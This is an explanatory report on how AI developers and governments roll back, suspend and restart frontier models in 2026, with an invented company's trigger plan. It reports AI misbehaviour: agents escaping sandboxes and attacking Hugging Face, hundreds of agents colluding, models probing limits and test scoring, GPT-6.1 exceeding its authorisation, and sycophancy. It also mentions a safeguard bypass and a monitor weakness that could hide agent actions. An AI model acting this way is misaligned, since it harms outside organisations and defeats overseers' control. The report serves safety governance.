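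OpenAI took about three days to notice that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, which was longer than the rollback itself took. It could then restore the previous version without working out which change was to blame, because that version contained none of them, though this also removed the useful changes. Choosing which version to restore was easy because the problem came from a single update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if each had made the model slightly more flattering, the choice would have been much harder.

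OpenAI has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and announce even small updates.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although it had not ordered the company to cut off every user. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was open only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

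On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter under export control law. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone that day but kept its older models available.

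Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

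Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed nothing new. In the company's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, sending users back to an older Claude model did not remove the ability that had alarmed the government, because earlier versions already had it, as they would after a gradual rise. Officials may have feared that the same trick would unlock the stronger skills that only the new model had. Anthropic insists that it didn't, but the company wanted its models back and supplied much of the public evidence.

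The government's decision process also drew criticism. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. According to S&P Global (2026), other agencies did not formally review the order, and the official in charge of export controls said the law didn't require them to. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long treated remote use of software as outside these controls. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A government that plans to rely on withdrawal in an emergency needs legal authority that courts will uphold.

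The department restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

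*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter about lifting the restrictions. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards.

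The technical fix was much narrower than the suspension. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which amounts to a rollback for that request. But the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for rating such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The criteria are how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first of these. An agreed scale would help a developer or government decide between a better filter and full withdrawal before an emergency, while each side has less reason to favour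 one answer.

### Who loses when a model disappears?

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the order took the best models away from the people who find and fix software flaws, while foreign hackers would keep using similar tools. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the former White House cyber official Camille Stewart Gloster said defenders have limited time to strengthen their systems before attackers learn to make full use of AI. A blunt restriction shortens that time and may push people towards less visible ways of getting access.

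The arguments against the order partly conflict. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, defenders could keep using them for the same work. Defenders lost more if Fable 5 was much better than its predecessors, but then a way around its safeguards was also more dangerous. The objection is strongest for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already chosen that model's users, they were using it for defence, and Amazon's technique concerned Fable 5.

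Partial restrictions can spare many of these people. The government eventually accepted this when it let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again before the public got Fable 5 back. Anthropic could also have kept Fable 5 available for subjects such as law or biology while sending all computer security requests to Opus 4.8. That would have inconvenienced programmers for 18 days, but most other users would hardly have noticed.

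But a partial restriction depends on safeguards that work. The government had just learned of a way around Fable 5's filters, so it had some reason to distrust a new filter until it had been tested. Allowlists can also fail. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping its model open to approved customers, then withdraws it from them too because attackers could break into their accounts. An allowlist will also leave out some defenders. The exemption of 26 June covered US organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended.

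The order was meant to be partial, but the suspension became total because Anthropic couldn't tell which users the order covered. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would have kept the models running for Americans, though they would have reduced users' privacy somewhat, and foreign users and staff would still have lost access. Some European lawmakers saw the episode as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for AI services that Europe depends on.

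Even a good partial restriction may leave in place some skills that are useful to both attackers and defenders. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and saw Amazon's findings, said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. A developer can reduce this conflict by checking who is asking, but not by looking at the request alone.

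### What no rollback undoes

Published weights are the clearest example of something that cannot be rolled back, because nobody can recall the copies. After each release, the public keeps at least that model's level of ability, even if the developer returns its own service to a weaker model. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, and the thief may be harder to find. Even a business partner with a legitimate copy can undermine a rollback unless its contract requires it to follow the developer's restrictions.

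Cloud companies could provide a partial remedy. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, and most work on that scale happens in data centres owned by a few providers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these providers could help find and shut down a harmful service built on published weights. This would not work against a smaller model run on someone's own machine, or against a government with its own data centre.

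Published weights can also make another company's model less safe. O'Brien and colleagues describe attackers using a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on a stronger, closed model. Its developer has to withdraw it, although neither the closed model nor its filters have changed.

Developers also cannot take back information that a model has already given out. The GPT-4o rollback, for example, did not help anyone who had already acted on the model's bad advice. If a user asks for a pathogen design, the developer can block the account, but once the user has shared the design, this only prevents further requests. A filter therefore has to stop such an answer before it reaches the user. A method for breaking into a program loses most of its value once everyone has repaired the flaw, but a pathogen design could remain dangerous for decades.

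Agents are harder to roll back because their actions continue to have effects after the model stops. In 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost $440 million in under an hour, and switching it off could not bring the money back. An AI agent might have sent messages, deleted files, created accounts or left other programs running. The developer or customer then has to trace each action through the logs, cancel passwords and access keys, and repair what it can. It is easier to require human approval before an agent takes irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a payment.

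A withdrawn model may also have helped build its successor by writing training data, grading answers or changing the training code. Removing the older model leaves those contributions in place. Suppose a model starts producing training data on day 60 of its successor's 100-day training run, and on day 90 testers discover that the data is unsafe. If the developer saved a checkpoint on day 60, it can restart from there and lose 30 days of work. Without such a checkpoint, or without records of what the model contributed, the developer may have to start again or accept a successor it can't fully trust. If the successor has already helped train a third model, the developer has to check that one too. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research gives the company a chance to find faults before the model contributes to a successor.

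## How quickly have developers noticed, stopped and restarted?

The 2026 incidents give real response times to compare with the invented ones in the earlier examples. Nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. When another OpenAI model got out in September, the company's monitors detected it within 15 minutes. Restarting took weeks after the first incident and 11 days after the second.

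The dates below come from the companies' posts and from news reports. Where these give no exact date, the cell is empty.

| Case | Event | Detection | First restriction | Disclosure | Restart or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | | | 30 July | |
| Incident at a Medicare portal | 18 June | | | 10 September, to the government | |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 28 August, for the largest run |
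| OpenAI's Astra may be Critical | | 6 August | 7 August | 7 August | 3 September, limited release |
| OpenAI's research model reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | 1 October |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | | | | 28 September | 17 November, as GPT-6.2 Astra |

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. METR investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought they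 were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic's breaches also happened during tests. In July, the company disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been misconfigured. Meta disclosed a similar case around the start of August. A model it was developing hacked an outside system because a testing company had made a configuration error, according to an article posted by US Representative Ted Lieu's office.

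| Case | From event to detection | From event to first disclosure | From detection to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest breach | | 3 to 4 months | |
| Medicare portal | | 84 days | |
| Hugging Face | 7 to 9 days | 3 to 5 days, by the victim | 39 days, for the largest run |
| September breach | Up to 15 minutes | About 5 days | 11 days |

Disclosure was slowest in the first two cases, perhaps partly because the developers were slow to discover the incidents. Accounts can also differ on how serious an incident was. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had visited US government websites. Associated Press (2026) called this unauthorised access, while CBS News reported that the models had reached publicly available information on the sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Both could be accurate, since an agent may exceed its instructions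 by reading a page that anyone can open.

### From nine days to fifteen minutes

OpenAI was slow to notice the July attack partly because its monitoring had gaps. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and large reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring did not cover every training run or other use of a model with tools.

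The company has since built a layered monitoring system. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to other models, which examine the reasoning and tool use. It then goes to automated investigators that can read the whole record and call in a person. The small detectors can run all the time because the checks that need more computing power run only when something looks wrong.

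OpenAI tested the system by replaying the record of the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had been running it in July, the company would probably have had time to stop the agents.

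A replay is a fairly easy test, because OpenAI designed the system after learning what had happened. The September breach is better evidence. A research model in training found a configuration error and used it to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI has not made public when it stopped that run. If staff had used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm, the order to stop would have come about 45 minutes after the breach, and the Control Room could have cut off the model's output within another 35 seconds.

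Forty-five minutes is short compared with the 30 hours that the July agents needed, but future agents may work faster. Slightly more than five doublings in speed would eliminate this 40-fold margin. If their speed doubled every six months, that would take less than three years. A single jump in ability could eliminate it sooner.

Public disclosure has not sped up as much. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so outsiders could not question the conditions of the restart before it happened. Announcing a restart in advance would be easier than reporting an incident quickly, because the company chooses when to restart.

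### What set off each stop

Only the August restrictions on Astra began with a capability test. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concluded on the night of 6 August, based on expert assessments and several days of evaluations, that it could not rule out Critical ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. On a strict reading, the rule applies once a model reaches the Critical level, so OpenAI acted somewhat earlier than the wording requires. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

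The other stops had less to do with capability thresholds. OpenAI's two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says that the attack did not involve Astra, its first Critical model, so the framework had not required safeguards during development for the models that carried it out.

OpenAI ran the models in the test without their usual protections because it expected the sandbox to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the protections on its public models at the time would have prevented the attack. The framework had tied safeguards mainly to a model's capability and whether it was about to be released, but the danger in July came from what an unreleased model could reach.

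By September OpenAI had a rule about behaviour, the 30-minute limit, and stopping the affected run was consistent with it. The company then also paused training and evaluation for all its most capable models, which the rule did not require. This was sensible if the same fault could exist elsewhere, but a competitor or government could not have predicted it from the published rules.

Anthropic also stopped some work after incidents. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described halting outside evaluations of cyber ability and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Unlike a training pause, halting evaluations can leave a developer unaware that a model has reached a warning trigger. A company that stops testing should therefore avoid giving the model wider access until the tests resume.

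The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was based on tests of its behaviour. According to a later OpenAI policy post, the company had introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before a model could go into wider internal use. Requiring an evaluation in advance isn't the same as publishing a threshold, because a company can still decide afterwards how good the result has to be.

A developer could set warning triggers for behaviour as it does for capabilities. OpenAI described a possible warning sign in a July post about a model built for long tasks. When earlier models met a restriction in their sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. A developer could count such attempts per thousand tasks and tighten its controls if the number rose, even if none had succeeded. The first successful escape would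 be a reason to stop at once.

### What OpenAI required before restarting

OpenAI restarted work in stages after the July attack. It first halted all uses of frontier models on its research computers in which the model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower, safer way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume under the new controls or needed more changes. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work to the new environments, which reduced one of the main drawbacks of a pause, the loss of research that might make the next model safer.

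The company also restarted small runs before large ones. This limits the damage from a mistake, although small runs may not show a problem that appears only in a more capable model. The company restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, after setting stricter requirements for the training environment, while still holding back some small experimental runs.

The second escape came 23 days after the large run restarted. It shows that the summer's repairs had left at least one way to escape, but it doesn't prove that the run restarted too early, because OpenAI has not identified that run as the source.

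Before the next restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. It had already cut many of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, keeping some for purposes such as logging and checking identities. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the remaining services. OpenAI fixed them, tightened its networks further, and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down models. It resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

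Under the new condition, models in training would have no internet access until OpenAI judged its safeguards adequate. This is easier to check than a general promise to be careful, because someone can test whether a model has a connection. But OpenAI still decides when the ban ends. In September it had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," but it did not specify what would make it confident.

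OpenAI is also careful to limit what it claims about its tests. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors. A difficult route might remain, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. That may be good enough if the monitors respond in time, but the restart then depends on them.

Outsiders had found problems with the monitors. On 22 October METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A stronger restart condition would require the people who found a flaw to test whether it is gone.

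### Safety cases

OpenAI proposed a more demanding condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, the kind of written argument that Google DeepMind requires before releasing some models. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

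A safety case differs from a checklist because it has to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose a developer claims that the next 30 days of a training run will not harm anyone outside the company. It might support this with three smaller claims:

- The model cannot reach the internet.
- If it does, the monitors will notice within 15 minutes.
- Staff can stop it before it does serious damage.

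The developer would then need evidence for each claim, such as attempts to break out, replays of past incidents and timed drills. A reviewer could ask whether the drill took place at night, or whether a model might do serious damage in less than 15 minutes.

This structure also gives a clear reason to stop. If the model reaches the internet, the first claim is false and the developer can no longer rely on the original argument. To restart, the developer has to repair the argument as well as the fault. It might show that the connection is closed and that no similar one exists, or drop the first claim and rely more heavily on the other two. Without a written argument, a developer could more easily fix one error and assume that the rest is still sound.

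*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as development. A safety case for training is harder to make because the model changes during the run. An argument based on what the model could do on day 10 may fail by day 40. The developer could give each case an expiry date, or limit it to a range of test scores and require a new one if a checkpoint scores above that range.

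OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they cannot yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. However, the reasons it gave for the October restart were the tests, the repairs, and the better monitoring and shutdown systems.

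A safety case can still be wrong, and the people who write it usually want the run to continue, so its quality depends on who can reject it. If the team that wrote it also decides whether to accept it, a long document may make people more confident without making the run much safer.

Anthropic restarted its paused training environments in stages. This makes it less reliant on any single argument, because it can check whether the new controls work in the lower-risk environments before restarting the others. It also tightened its rules for evaluations, and Exame (2026) reports that this included temporarily halting some tests that gave models internet access. Without those tests, the company is less certain what its models would do online, so a test without internet access is a weak basis for later giving a model that access.

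### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing it from giving up too easily.

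The decision is surprising given OpenAI's results for the original Astra less than a month earlier. The company had built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and surrounded them with security systems that the model could choose to attack. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, yet Astra's immediate successor did not meet the company's standard for respecting limits.

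Behaviour can therefore get worse from one version to the next, even as capabilities improve. Even if a model makes no attempt in 100 independent tests, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, by a common statistical rule. Astra may also have behaved better because it recognised some of the tests.

Withholding GPT-6.1 was easier than the rollbacks described earlier because the public had never used it. Customers could stay on GPT-6 Astra, the last accepted version, and missed only the new version's improvements. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing that it would withhold GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the new frontier model for the most difficult projects.

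In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, argues that replacing a model that fails a review is usually better than waiting for people to get used to its faults. But he says the replacement has to pass a test that its developers haven't trained it to pass. Training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove the cause, so developers need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. He also says OpenAI has not publicly defined "scope and authorisation". Without a definition and a pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or how much better its successor is.

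### Why restarting should take more evidence than stopping

A developer should stop on weak evidence and restart only on strong evidence, partly because a clean test result is less reassuring after an incident. Suppose a test finds an escape route 80% of the time if one exists. Before an ordinary training run, the developer might think there is a 5% chance of such a route. After a model has escaped, the developer might put the chance of a second route at 50%, because the first one showed that earlier checks were unreliable.

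| Independent tests that find nothing | Remaining risk, starting at 5% | Remaining risk, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.8% |

One clean test reduces the risk to about 1% before an ordinary run, but after an escape it takes three to reach the same level. The tests must be different enough to find different faults, and any test that finds one must be repeated after the repair. By this standard, the discovery of weaknesses in almost every remaining service at OpenAI was a reason for another full round of tests, but the published accounts don't make clear whether one took place.

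Risk estimates also rise and fall with each new result. If a developer stops whenever its estimate goes above 5% and restarts whenever it falls below 5%, small errors in the estimate could make it stop and restart repeatedly. Stopping at 5% and restarting at 1% would prevent this, just as a thermostat turns the heating off at a slightly higher temperature than it turns it on.

Commercial pressure can also push developers to restart too soon. During a pause, a developer sees the commercial losses from waiting every day, while the harm from restarting too soon is uncertain and may fall on others. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. A restart condition written before the pause is harder to weaken than one managers choose after several weeks of delay.

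The main objection is that a difficult restart makes people reluctant to stop. An engineer who expects a false alarm to delay the company by a month may wait for proof. A developer can avoid most of this problem by letting work resume immediately if staff can show what caused the alarm and that nothing dangerous happened. The stricter conditions should apply only when the alarm was real or nobody can explain it. Restoring low-risk work first also makes a cautious stop less disruptive.

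### Too weak or needless?

Many critics welcome the pauses but don't want public safety to depend on companies choosing to make them. Barez was glad that OpenAI was willing to stop a release and wants independent oversight of how it makes such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at the University of Sheffield, called the move a small step and argued that the goal should be enforceable limits set by governments, not slowing down. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing a model that misses its safety standard to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He would slow deployment while continuing the research needed to understand the risks.

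Baronchelli also thinks tests of one agent at a time can miss what happens when many work together, and he has found in his research that group size can change the outcome. The July attack, which involved hundreds of agents, supports his concern. A restart test that releases one agent into a sandbox would not show whether a group could pool what its members had learned to escape together.

Some people inside the companies are worried too. According to Exame, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions about options that included keeping future models inside the laboratories and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Employees told Axios that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had become more capable and harder to control in internal tests. Neither company has announced a general halt, and Anthropic warned that keeping a model inside does not remove the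 risk. The models involved in the Hugging Face attack, for example, had not been released.

Some members of the US Congress want powers that don't depend on the companies. They have worked on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and in early September two lawmakers introduced the first legislation to pause AI development. Semafor called the pause legislation largely symbolic.

Others think the alarm behind the pauses is exaggerated. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", and President Trump called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". Opponents of a slowdown also argue that restrictions would help China overtake the United States. David Sacks accepts that caution is warranted but thinks the warnings are "becoming a panic". He wants companies to manage the risks themselves, so he objects to compulsory pauses rather than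 voluntary ones.

These arguments are weaker against the pauses of 2026 than against a general slowdown, because people can object to a company's agents breaking into other people's computers without believing that AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July, and it paused to repair the systems that had allowed it.

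The pauses also delayed progress only slightly. Even if all progress had stopped, the loss at the normal pace on the Epoch index would have been about half a point over 11 days and about 1.6 points over the 39 days before the largest run restarted. Both are far less than the largest single step between record-holders. Pauses of this length can give engineers time to repair a known fault, but they would add little to the time available for solving a problem that nobody yet understands.

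## How would one plan handle both a slow rise and a jump?

A plan that covers both cases needs several kinds of trigger. A monthly check on the pace of progress can detect a slow rise but may detect a jump weeks late, while an alarm for large jumps may never go off during a slow rise.

The plan below is for an invented company, Larkfield, and uses the figures from the earlier examples. Larkfield's capability index normally rises by 1.25 points a month. The company believes danger begins at 200 points, and it needs four months to build stronger safeguards. It scores a new version every month and fully assesses every third one. During training, it also runs a short set of tests on each night's checkpoint.

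| Trigger | Action | Person responsible | Time limit | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level: the index reaches 186.9 | Build stronger safeguards and put no more capable version into use; stop training at 191.9 | Safety chief | 2 days to start, 4 months to finish | Outside testers fail to defeat the safeguards |
| Pace: the running total of excess gains passes 4 | Hold the next version, recalculate the level trigger and run full tests | Head of testing | 2 days to recalculate, 14 days for the tests | The version passes and is below the new level trigger, or the safeguards are ready |
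| Single step: a checkpoint scores at least 5 points above the last one | Pause the run, lock the weights and repeat the test | Engineer on duty, then safety chief | 1 hour to pause, 12 hours to repeat, 72 hours to decide | The repeat shows an error, or staff can explain the gain and full tests find no danger |
| Behaviour: the model escapes its sandbox, or its blocked attempts double | Cut off the model and save the logs | Anyone on the monitoring shift | 15 minutes | Staff have fixed the cause, and three different tests find nothing |
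| Missing test: a result is late, or too uncertain to rule out danger | Allow no wider access | Head of testing, then chief executive | Same day, then 14 days to decide | A valid result, or a substitute test that the board accepts |

The margin formula sets the level trigger. The stopping line at 191.9 leaves room for one more large step and for test error. If a deadline passes without a decision, the restriction stays in place. One person can stop a model, but restarting it requires two people, including someone from outside the training team. Larkfield would need separate level triggers for skills such as hacking.

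Weaker signs of bad behaviour call for a graded response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a scale on which level 2 covers isolated incidents in use, level 3 a consistent pattern across several incidents, and level 4 strategic concealment and measurable harm. Larkfield could use such a scale to decide how closely to watch a model, but it shouldn't wait for a pattern before responding to an escape.

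### Nine months at twice the old pace

In the first scenario, Larkfield starts at 165 points, and each monthly version gains 2.5. No single gain looks alarming. If monthly gains vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, a gain that large would occur about one month in four even at the normal pace.

| Month | Index | Running total | Triggers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 0 | None |
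| 3 | 172.5 | 1.9 | None |
| 6 | 180 | 3.75 | None |
| 7 | 182.5 | 4.4 | Pace, then level |
| 9 | 187.5 | 5.6 | Level, even without recalculating |

For six months Larkfield restricts nothing. Each version passes its review, and the head of testing sees only that gains have been somewhat above average. The plan could fail here if people get used to the rise. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that it won't be news when AI systems try a little harder to escape than before. The running total helps because it doesn't depend on anyone being surprised.

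In month 7 the total passes 4. Larkfield now knows that progress has probably sped up, but not why or for how long. The head of testing holds back the new version and recalculates the level trigger. At the doubled pace the safety margin is 18.1 points, so the trigger moves down to 181.9, which the index has already passed, so the safety chief starts work on safeguards at once. The month-6 version, at 180 points, stays in service, and neither staff nor customers get anything stronger.

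The danger at this point is that managers could argue that 182.5 is only just over the threshold, or that the acceleration will soon end. Larkfield should therefore have decided beforehand how to recalculate.

By month 9 the fast pace has continued, and the newest model, still in a closed environment, scores 187.5. With only the original level trigger, Larkfield would start work on its safeguards now and finish in month 13, two months after the index crossed the threshold at which training must stop. Because Larkfield started in month 7, it should finish in month 11, just as the index reaches that threshold. Even a short delay would then halt training and put the safety chief under pressure to accept unfinished safeguards.

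### Six points overnight

In the second scenario, Larkfield has been improving at its normal pace and its running total is zero. One evening's checkpoint scores 176, the same as the version customers use. The next morning's checkpoint scores 182, and a gain of six points would normally take almost five months.

At first Larkfield has only one surprising result from a short test. The engineer on duty pauses the run within an hour and lets only the testing team use the new checkpoint. Customers notice nothing. The plan fails at this step if the short test doesn't cover the new ability, since no alarm would go off. It also fails if the engineer is afraid to stop an expensive run without permission.

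Over the next 12 hours, the team tests both checkpoints again, using a second harness in case a bug in the scoring software caused the result. If random error in each night's change has a standard deviation of 2 points, it would set off this alarm by itself two or three times a year. At half a day each, those false alarms would take a little over a day from training each year.

If the gain is real, the safety chief has until the end of the third day to decide what to do. The index is still 4.9 points below the level trigger, but if the whole gain came from one skill, that skill may have improved far more than the average. If the specialised tests can't rule out danger by then, the missing-test rule applies and the run stays paused. The safety chief is most likely to restart the run by mistake at this stage, because three days is too short to find rare behaviour and the idle computers are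 costing money.

Larkfield could go back to the previous evening's checkpoint and lose one night's work. But repeating the same training may produce the same jump, so staff have to find out what changed. If they decide to keep the new ability, they should start building stronger safeguards before they resume training, since another jump of the same size would take the index to 188, past the level trigger.

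The pace trigger would also have caught this jump, but perhaps four weeks later, because Larkfield updates the running total only once a month.

### The two cases compared

| | Slow rise | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Small excesses that add up over seven months | One result far above the last |
| Main error | Accepting the new pace as normal | Trusting a single test, whether it shows danger or safety |
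| First action | Hold the next version and recalculate the level trigger | Pause the run within an hour |
| Rollback target | The month-6 version, which stays in service | The previous evening's checkpoint; customers keep the version they have |
| Cost of a false alarm | A release delayed by two weeks, about once every two years | Half a day of training, two or three times a year |

Larkfield can afford a more sensitive alarm for jumps because it can check one in half a day.

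Each trigger has its own first step, so Larkfield can act before deciding whether it faces a slow rise or a jump. This helps because rehearsals have shown that people in a crisis often disagree about what is happening.

### What rehearsals have found

RAND, an American research organisation, has run tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasted two hours, so it had about 13 or 14 players on average.

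*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario, which began in spring 2025. Players acted as senior US security officials advising the president. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with no clear culprit. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

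The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it, but if an AI agent had escaped, they wanted China's help to contain it. They didn't think they could do both, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Similarly, Larkfield's engineer can pause the run before anyone knows why the score jumped.

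Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down particular systems but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the companies that owned them could switch them off at short notice.

In a series of European exercises, officials had the more basic problem of lacking agreed triggers for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding to it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, an invented model that the players' own government had backed, for cyberattacks. The officials also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks.

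Halfway through, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the officials lost the influence they'd had over a single developer. Larkfield's plan has the same gap because it covers only Larkfield's own models.

A year earlier, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. It advised developers to write escalation rules and practise them regularly.

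*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action that bypassed the government's usual procedures. Agreeing on time limits in advance would leave less room for this disagreement during a crisis.

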